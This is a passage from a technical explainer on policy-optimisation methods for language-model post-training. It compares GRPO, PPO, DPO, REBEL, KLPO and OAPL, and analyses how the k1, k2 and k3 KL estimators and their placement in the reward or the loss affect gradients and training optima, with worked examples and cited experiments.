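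GRPO is otherwise close to PPO. It keeps the one-sided clipping, which is why Qi and colleagues classify it as a variant of PPO. The main difference is that standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The program can therefore recompute the penalty at each gradient step, as in the two-anchor update. Whether the penalty's gradient is correct depends on how the program estimates the KL.

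Dividing by the standard deviation changes the optimum. For a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient is $1/\sigma$ times the gradient for the original reward with a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so the penalty has at most half its nominal strength. It is weaker still on prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Subtracting the group mean is less of a problem, because including each response's own reward in the mean only shrinks the advantages by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ compared with using the mean of the other responses.

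Published formulas also differ in what they clip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* writes the ratio for the whole response, while *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a separate ratio for each token. With $c = 0.2$ and 500 tokens, a whole-response ratio reaches the upper clipping limit when the average token's log-probability rises by only 0.0004. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* also drops the KL penalty to simplify the method and save memory. This leaves only the moving anchor, so the policy drifts as it does under repeated REPS updates.

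### How the methods compare

The direction of the KL matters less for small updates than for large ones. If a policy moves from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, the KL is 0.0050 nats in both directions, so *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* can treat PPO with a penalty in either direction as approximately the same mirror-descent update. For large updates the exact solutions differ. A penalty on KL(new ‖ old) multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential of the advantage, whereas a penalty on KL(old ‖ new), the direction in the TRPO paper, divides them by a constant minus the advantage. Neu and colleagues' convergence result for exact TRPO uses the exponential form, so it applies only approximately to the published algorithm.

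The table lists each method's anchors in its usual form. For PPO, it assumes the clipped version with an RLHF penalty.

| Method | Anchor | KL direction | Type of limit | How the network changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Sampling policy | KL(old ‖ new) | Hard, on the average over states | One approximate natural-gradient step, shortened to meet the limit |
| PPO | Sampling policy, through clipping; reference, through the reward | None for clipping; KL(new ‖ reference) for the penalty | Soft | Several gradient steps, with no separate fit |
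| REPS | Distribution of the collected data | KL(new ‖ old) | Hard for the reweighting, not for the fit | Weighted maximum likelihood after exact reweighting |
| MPO | Current policy | KL(new ‖ old) for the reweighting; KL(old ‖ new) for the fit | Hard in both stages | Weighted maximum likelihood within a KL limit |
| GRPO | Sampling policy, through clipping; reference, through the loss | None for clipping; KL(new ‖ reference) for the penalty | Soft | Several gradient steps, with no separate fit or critic |

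## Fitting the optimal policy directly by regression or from preferences

PPO and GRPO follow an estimated gradient of the penalised objective and never use the formula for $\pi^*$. Other methods start from that formula and adjust the network until its probabilities satisfy it, a division that Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, also draw. Its rearranged form, already used in the second proof of the optimum, is

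$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing the log-ratio for any response takes one pass through each model. A policy that satisfies the equation for every response is the Boltzmann-optimal policy. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing it.

### Direct preference optimisation

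Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, remove $Z$ by working with preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy itself. With $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the loss for one pair is

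$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this classification loss, averaged over a fixed set of pairs. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. The quantity $\hat r$ acts as an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that its form can represent any reward function up to an irrelevant constant for each prompt. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.64, −0.64, 0.36 and 2.36, which are the original rewards minus $\log Z$.

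Suppose a labeller prefers the fourth response in that example to the first. Their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5 respectively under the reference policy, and 0.10 and 0.40 under the policy partway through training. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The margin is 0.92, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 71% and the loss is 0.34. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both implicit rewards were zero, and it would be 0.018 at $\pi^*$, where the margin is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same probabilities give a margin of 0.092 and a loss of 0.65, so the policy must move further from the reference to fit the label equally well.

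The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ is 0.50 at the start, 0.29 in the example and 0.018 at the optimum, so pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

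A preference label records which response the labeller preferred, but not by how much. If the first and fourth responses differ by 4 points, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 1.8% of labellers choose the worse one. Because of this disagreement, the average loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 4. With a single label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, for any $\beta$. Only early stopping and the weights shared with other pairs then limit how far the policy moves, which is one way DPO can over-optimise.

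### Regression on reward differences

When a reward model or a checker can score responses, a method can use the size of the reward gap. REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, introduced, works in rounds. The sampling policy writes two responses $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt, and the network minimises

$$\Big(\eta \Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid x)}\Big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

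The partition function cancels as in DPO, but the anchor is now the sampling policy. The paper's $\eta$ is the inverse of the one used here. If the example's reference is the sampling policy and $\eta = 2$, the probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40 give a scaled log-ratio difference of 1.83. The reward difference is 4, so the squared error is 4.70. The error is zero when the log-ratios differ by 2, and the loss has a finite target like this for every pair.

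If REBEL's least-squares regression fits all pairs exactly, it gives the REPS update. AWR approaches the same kind of target by weighted likelihood. Gao and colleagues show that solving REBEL's regression with a single Gauss–Newton step, a standard method for least-squares problems, gives the natural-gradient update that TRPO approximates. REBEL needs neither a critic nor clipping. However, its anchor policy changes every round, so the policy drifts as it does under repeated REPS updates unless the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the fixed reference.

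### KLPO fits the unknown constant

Zhang's KLPO, revised in October 2026, treats the term with $Z$ as an unknown constant $c(x)$ and fits it together with the policy. The condition for the optimal update from the sampling policy is

$$\eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - c(x)$$

For any current policy $\pi_\theta$, the constant with the smallest squared error over the sampling policy's responses is the average of $r - \eta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$. The average of the negative log-ratio is a KL divergence, so

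$$c_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}[r(x,y)] + \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The constant is now calculated from the sample mean of the reward plus $\eta$ times a KL term, instead of from the average of $e^{r/\eta}$, which depends heavily on rare high rewards. This KL averages over the sampling policy's responses, so its direction is the reverse of the RLHF penalty's. In the four-response example with $\eta = 2$, the constant starts at the mean reward, 0.80. When the policy reaches the target, the KL is 0.17 nats and the constant is $0.80 + 2 \times 0.17 = 1.14$, the exact value of $\eta \log Z$.

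With this constant, the loss is proportional to the variance of $r - \eta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$ among responses to the same prompt. In practice, implementations subtract the average of this quantity over a group of responses. With two responses, this is REBEL's loss up to a constant factor.

### Stale data without importance weights

PPO's objective is an average over the responses of the policy in training. Estimating it from another policy's responses requires an importance weight, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, on each one. The regression condition holds for each response separately. A least-squares fit therefore has the same exact solution under any sampling distribution that can produce every response, and no reweighting is necessary. Zhang shows that the gradients differ by precisely this factor. With $d = \eta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) - r + c$, they are

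$$\text{penalised reward: } -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\, d\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\Big], \qquad \text{regression loss: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[d\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

Training raises the penalised reward and lowers the regression loss, so both take the same step when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$.

The importance weight matters most when the data come from an old version of the model. An agent's episode can last minutes, and the machines that generate episodes keep using an old checkpoint while training continues. If each of a response's 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely since then, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would dominate the batch, and clipping the weights to prevent this biases the update. In the regression,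 the same changes appear as log-ratios of about 10 and −10.

When the anchor uses probabilities logged by the generating program, it also includes any numerical differences between that program and the training program, but errors in the logs still distort the fit.

Without the weights, regression minimises an average squared log-ratio instead of the reverse KL, so it can produce a different policy if the network cannot represent the target. If the data come from several old versions of the policy, each version implies its own target, and the fitted policy is a compromise that depends on the share of data from each.

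*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights for stale data. It fits the log-ratio between the policy and the fixed reference to the current policy's penalised advantage. With fresh samples, its gradient step matches that of the penalised objective, but with other samples a step is not guaranteed to improve that objective. Do and colleagues note that their weights tend to shrink as responses get longer, which favours shorter reasoning.

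### Errors in the constant change the target

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same regression in a method called OAPL. OAPL estimates the constant from a group of $G$ responses as $\eta \log \big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_i e^{r_i/\eta}\big)$ and holds it fixed during training. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that an error in this estimate changes the policy that minimises the loss. In PPO, an error in the baseline adds noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

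With a finite group, OAPL's estimate makes the target more extreme than the Boltzmann target and very sensitive to small errors. This explains why Ritter and colleagues used separate temperatures for the constant and the log-ratio. Raising the constant's temperature moves the constant towards the mean reward and makes the target more cautious.

Sakhi and colleagues instead use the advantage $r_i - \bar r + \eta$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. When this advantage is $5\eta$, exponential reweighting would multiply a response's probability by 148, while their target multiplies it by at most 3.7. They compared their version with OAPL on mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model and data 32 to 256 updates old. OAPL became unstable at low temperatures and long lags, while their version remained stable.

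Their version gains stability by giving up the Boltzmann target. Zhang's group centring keeps that target, even with two responses, because its expected loss is $(G-1)/G$ times the exact loss and so has the same minimiser. Zhang leaves large-scale tests to later work, so it is unknown whether group centring is as stable in practice.

### Response-level and token-level targets

The response-level target multiplies the sampling policy's probability for a whole response by $e^{r/\eta}$. This requires a separate normalising constant for each prompt and each version of the sampling policy. The constant can't be estimated from a single response, because the estimate would equal that response's own value, and subtracting it would always leave zero.

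KLPO's token-level version sets a target for each next token, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\eta}$ up to normalisation, where $A$ is the sampling policy's advantage. Advantages average to zero under that policy, so the fitted constant is $\eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))$, which requires only two next-token distributions. Zhang removes the critic by using the final reward in place of the advantage. This requires subtracting the sampling policy's average from the gradient of each token's log-probability. Randomness in later tokens adds noise but no bias to the gradient estimate, so one response per prompt is enough.

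The token-level target uses average rewards instead of soft values, so it gives the best response in the earlier two-token example a probability of 0.48 at $\eta = 1$, compared with 0.53 for the response-level target. For an agent whose tools return random results, the token-level target avoids the earlier problem of lucky outcomes because it reweights only the agent's choices.

The table compares what each method needs.

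| Method | Training responses | Responses per prompt | Critic | Feedback | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | From a recent policy | One | Yes | Scores | Yes, clipped |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | Two | No | Preference labels | No |
| REBEL | New pairs each round | Two | No | Scores | No |
| OAPL | From one older policy | A group | No | Scores | No |
| KLPO, response level | From older policies | Two or more, or a separate estimate of the constant | No | Scores | No |
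| KLPO, token level | From older policies | One | No | Scores | No |

### When the data miss the best responses

The claim that any sampling distribution gives the same solution depends on the data eventually including every response, but a real dataset has only a handful per prompt. In the DPO example, suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the rejected one's falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The margin and loss are still 0.92 and 0.34, as they were when the preferred response's probability rose to 0.10. But the other two responses now have a combined probability of 0.875, up from 0.45, and the data contain no information about either.

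If one of those responses is bad, offline DPO cannot detect it. A PPO run would soon sample it and, if the reward model gave it a low score, reduce its probability. The KL penalty would also apply to it, because PPO measures the log-ratio on the policy's own output.

PPO cannot reinforce a good response that it never samples, but its coverage improves as it learns. In the four-response example, the chance that ten draws all miss the best response falls from 60% to 10% after one exact update at $\eta = 2$, and to 0.05% after a second. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) cautions that online preference methods still depend on what the model generates, so they cannot overcome the problem when good behaviour remains very rare.

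Gao and colleagues make the dependence on coverage precise. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ for a policy $\pi$ that REBEL should match. After $T$ rounds with a mean squared fitting error of $\epsilon$, the best policy found falls short of $\pi$ in expected reward by at most a constant times

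$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

In the four-response example, $C$ is 10.6 for the $\beta = 1$ optimum with data from the reference. In the earlier case where the optimum gives 99.8% probability to a one-in-a-million response, $C$ is about a million, so the bound multiplies the typical fitting error by about a thousand. A smaller $\beta$ moves the optimum further from the reference and raises $C$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the data needed by any offline preference method that samples only from the starting policy. The extra data needed because of poor coverage can be exponentially larger than for DPO with fresh samples.

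Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing DPO's pairs from the reference policy. If the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, they first train a reference on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference and that model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) notes that preference data now often come from teacher models instead of the policy being trained. It adds a penalty on the reference's greedy response, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, because the pairs may not contain that response.

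### Evidence on direct and online methods

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that online methods had a clear advantage in summarising Reddit posts. The table shows their results for 2.8-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 judging the summaries against human-written ones.

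| Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

DPO reached about the same proxy reward as PPO, but at more than twice the KL and with a much lower win rate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because DPO trained on an existing preference dataset while the other methods received reward-model scores for their own outputs.

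In another experiment, Gao and colleagues removed this difference by training DPO and the first round of REBEL on the same Llama 3 responses, ranked by the same reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and 48.3% with REBEL, so the choice of loss made only a modest difference when the data were the same. A second round of REBEL raised the win rate to 50.0%, and a third did not help.

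Later work separates the effect of fresh responses from that of the labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats freshness as a matter of degree, set by how often the generating model receives the latest weights. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the explicit preference model is a key reason iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. An offline method that learned from such a model's predicted probabilities performed comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Some of the apparent benefit of online training may therefore come from better labels.

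Offline training is most attractive when each new sample takes a lot of resources to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train an agent that carries out long research tasks. The fine-tuned model, which is also the reference policy, generates several attempts at each task, and another language model scores them. Each of the best two attempts is paired with each of the worst two, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing pairs from the reference policy in this way.

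The strongest results for stale data come from Ritter and colleagues. On three mathematics competitions, OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance weights, even though OAPL updated its generating model only every 50 steps while GRPO's data were at most one step old. On programming problems, OAPL used two rounds of data, with a lag of about 400 updates. It matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a model trained with a version of GRPO, using about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy, so they compared against their own lower measurement. They also discarded every programming problem on which all eight initial responses failed, so this result does not test training on problems with no good response in the data.

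## Estimating the KL term and its gradient

PPO and GRPO need the KL divergence from the reference policy, or at least its gradient, at every update. The exact value is a sum over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it from sampled responses. The usual estimators are close to correct on average, but several ways of using them give the wrong gradient, including one that applies no penalty.

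### Three estimators of one quantity

At a single token position, the KL sum runs only over the vocabulary, so a program can compute it exactly. For GPT-2, this requires 50,257 probabilities from each model at every position, whereas a sampled estimate requires one. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) lists this extra computation among the reasons for sampling, along with the simpler code made possible by storing one log-probability per token.

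Draw a response $y$ from the policy and let $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The three estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first estimator, $k_1$, is the log-ratio. Its average is the KL divergence by definition, but it is negative for many samples, even though the divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar. The third, $k_3$, adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero under the policy, so $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$. The term also cancels much of the noise in $k_1$ because it has the opposite sign.

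Schulman compared the estimators on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single $k_1$ sample was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. A standard error of 10% of the true value would therefore require 40,000 samples with $k_1$ but about 200 with $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ was off by only 0.2%, but by 25% when the true KL was 0.5.

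Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) argues that this does not hold in general. If the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference often gives, $u$ is very large for that response, and the variance of $k_3$ can be infinite. The comparison also concerns only the value of the estimate, which a run logs, whereas training depends on the gradient.

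### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract $\beta$ times the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as PPO does with $k_1$ in the InstructGPT style. Or it can add $\beta$ times the estimate to the loss and differentiate through it, as GRPO does with $k_3$. The difference matters because the gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

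$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

The gradient has two parts because the weights affect both the estimate for a given response and how often the policy gives that response. Differentiating a loss on responses already sampled yields only the first part, and putting the penalty in the reward yields only the second.

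For $k_1$, the first part is the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so the second part is the whole gradient. $k_1$ therefore gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but as a loss it adds noise and no penalty. Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the same expression as $k_1$ in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent on samples from the current policy. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-u)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Tang and Munos derive the same result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), but they call this direction the reverse KL.

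Suppose a policy gives two responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. For the first response, $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are 0.470, 0.110 and 0.095. For the second, they are −0.916, 0.420 and 0.584. The true KL is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the first response's log-odds is 0.222. Because this gradient is positive, the penalty lowers the log-odds, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

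| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

When $k_3$ is used as a loss, the factor $1-u$ is 0.375 for the first response and −1.5 for the second, and $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.2 and −0.8 respectively. The average is $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = 0.300$, which is the forward-KL gradient.

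The two negative entries are worse than having no penalty, because they move the policy away from the reference. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ are larger for the second response, which is already less likely under the policy than under the reference, so penalising either one in the reward makes that response rarer still. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss gives the true gradient, since the two parts add to $-0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222$.

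The two gradients differ much more in strength when the policy is far from the reference. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the reference to give a response, the correct factor on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is 6.9, while $k_3$ as a loss gives 0.999. If it is 1,000 times less likely, the factors are −6.9 and −999. So $k_3$ as a loss gives only a weak correction when the policy has learned to overproduce a response, which is the usual pattern when a policy exploits a reward model, and it occasionally gives a huge gradient from a response that the policy rarely gives now.

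### The optimum that k3 as a loss implies

Since $k_3$ as a loss penalises the forward KL, it also changes the policy that training should reach. Treat a whole response as one action. The objective is now $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and with a multiplier $\lambda$ on the sum of the probabilities, the zero-derivative condition is

$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

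The constant $\lambda$ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 4.07. The probabilities are 0.123, 0.098, 0.072 and 0.707, compared with 0.097, 0.158, 0.215 and 0.530 for the Boltzmann-optimal policy. The mean reward is 3.07 instead of 2.71, and the reverse KL is 1.54 nats instead of 1.07. The worst response is more likely than either of the two middle responses.

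Under the forward-KL optimum, a response's probability falls in inverse proportion to $\lambda - r$, whereas under the Boltzmann-optimal policy it falls exponentially as the reward decreases. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and that response has reward −10 while all others have reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann-optimal policy gives the harmful response about once in 2.2 million responses, and the forward-KL optimum gives it about once in 1,100.

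Tang and Munos tested this in 100 runs of a problem with 100 possible actions. With the correct gradient, the policy ended closer to $\pi^*$ when each update used more samples. With $k_3$ as a loss, the policy stopped improving farther from $\pi^*$ and approached the forward-KL optimum instead. In a separate test where the only objective was to reduce the KL, the KL increased with $k_1$ as a loss, probably because the policy drifted at random.

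GRPO applies $k_3$ token by token to text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole-response distributions. The formula is therefore exact for a single choice but only approximate for long responses.

### Experiments with language models

The error matters more when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. With $\beta = 0.001$, using $k_3$ as a loss and using the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They attribute this to the two directions of KL nearly agreeing when the policy stays close to the reference. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the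 KL, while $k_3$ as a loss made little progress.

Liu and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, with fresh samples for every update. Using $k_1$ as a loss gave almost the same results as using no penalty. Using $k_2$ or $k_3$ as a loss kept the reward lower, but $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference, with steadier rewards and response lengths. Their $\beta$ is 500 times the one used for DeepSeek-R1, so a typical run would show smaller differences.

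*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports the broadest comparison. It covers Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on MATH, with $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each position and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

- With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed for both models at every $\beta$. The negative gradient in the two-response example suggests why.
- With $k_1$ as a loss, some runs were unstable, especially those with Llama. The noise it adds grows with $\beta$.
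- With $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss, training was stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave the better models.

At $\beta = 0.05$, using $k_1$ in the reward scored higher on average than using $k_3$ as a loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 15.94% and 3.65%, respectively. Scores fell as $\beta$ rose, so these results help show how to apply a KL penalty but give little evidence on whether to use one.

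The two setups in this comparison also differ in more than the direction of the KL. Their gradients differ in size at the same $\beta$ (0.222 and 0.300), and a penalty in the reward penalises each token for the divergence that follows it, which a token-level loss does not do. The team measured entropy and forward KL during training, but neither explained the gap. In a more informative test with $\beta = 0.1$, they put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which corrects its gradient. This version also outperformed $k_3$ as a loss alone.

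### The importance weight missing from GRPO

The results so far assume samples from the current policy, but after the first update on a batch, its samples come from an older one. PPO's ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ corrects for this by multiplying the whole advantage, including any KL penalty in the reward. GRPO's $k_3$ term is not multiplied by the ratio. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) identifies this omission as an error and replaces $k_3$ with $\rho_t k_3$.

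Suppose the samples in the two-response example come from an older policy with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Without the weight $\rho_t$, $k_3$ averages 0.291 instead of 0.193, and its gradient when used as a loss is 0.525 instead of 0.222. With the weight, the average is correct, and so is the gradient if the program also differentiates $\rho_t$.

The importance weight is useful even on fresh samples. Its value is then 1, but its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which supplies the part of the KL gradient that an ordinary loss omits. Adding the weight therefore corrects both the direction of the KL and the mismatch with the sampling policy.

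Using $k_1$ as a loss is harmful when the samples are stale. Minimising it lowers the average log-probability of responses that the sampling policy produced, which increases $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ and pushes the policy away from its own recent output. This is probably why the Qwen runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* collapsed at every $\beta$ with four updates per batch.

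A per-token weight corrects for the choice of that token but not for how often each policy reaches the text before it. None of the four configurations in that study is exactly right on stale data. Even so, when the generating model lagged well behind the trained one, using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty.

The evidence that the corrected weight improves results is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems for 400 steps. On the 2025 AIME competition, one of their reverse-KL versions scored 50.7%, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty. Their method also changes the clipping and regularly replaces the anchor policy, so the weight may account for only part of the gain. A correct gradient evidently does not guarantee a better model, since another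 of their versions has the same expected gradient before clipping but scored 45.4% on the 2024 competition, below DAPO's 54.4%.

### Charging a token for later divergence

The choice of one token affects the divergence of every later token. The gradient of the KL between whole responses is

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

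The inner sum runs from the current token to the end of the response. It omits earlier tokens because the current choice cannot change them. Differentiating the penalty separately at each token keeps only the $s = t$ term.

Suppose the policy and the reference both start a response in ordinary prose half the time and in terse shorthand the other half. After the prose opening the two models agree, but after the shorthand opening they diverge by 0.05 nats at each of the next 200 tokens. The first token's log-ratio is zero, so minimising a token-level loss does not push the policy away from the shorthand opening. The full gradient does, because it includes the 10 nats of divergence that follow that opening.

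Ignoring later divergence also shifts the optimum. In the earlier two-token example with $\beta = 1$, training with a token-level loss that has the correct local gradient gives the best response a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.53. The policy chooses B too often because the loss omits the KL penalty for the token after B. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, gradients for the whole response reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and summing only over the current and later tokens helped further.

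Placing $k_1$ in the reward includes the later terms, but it conflicts with GRPO's group normalisation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. If the reward contains the KL penalty, the division rescales the penalty too. In the extreme case, all the responses in a group are correct, so their rewards differ only in the KL penalty. $\beta$ then appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels, so even with $\beta = 0.001$, tiny penalties become full-sized advantages.

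Yao and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantage from the checker's reward alone. They then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of current and later log-ratios from each token's advantage. In their main experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The policy also kept more entropy and drifted less than with a token-level loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* did not divide by the standard deviation in its runs on fresh samples, which may be why $k_1$ in the reward worked well there.

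In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about later tokens and recommend a token-level loss. They accept that the whole-response gradient matches the stated objective, but report that it does not help when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable.

Noise is one possible reason. If 10,000 log-ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, their sum has a standard deviation of 30 nats, and the first token's advantage includes all of that noise. The noise changes this advantage by only about 0.03 when $\beta = 0.001$, but by about 3 when $\beta = 0.1$, which would outweigh the reward. The case for including later divergence is therefore strongest when $\beta$ is small or the responses are short. No published comparison varies length and $\beta$ together.

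### Top-k KL

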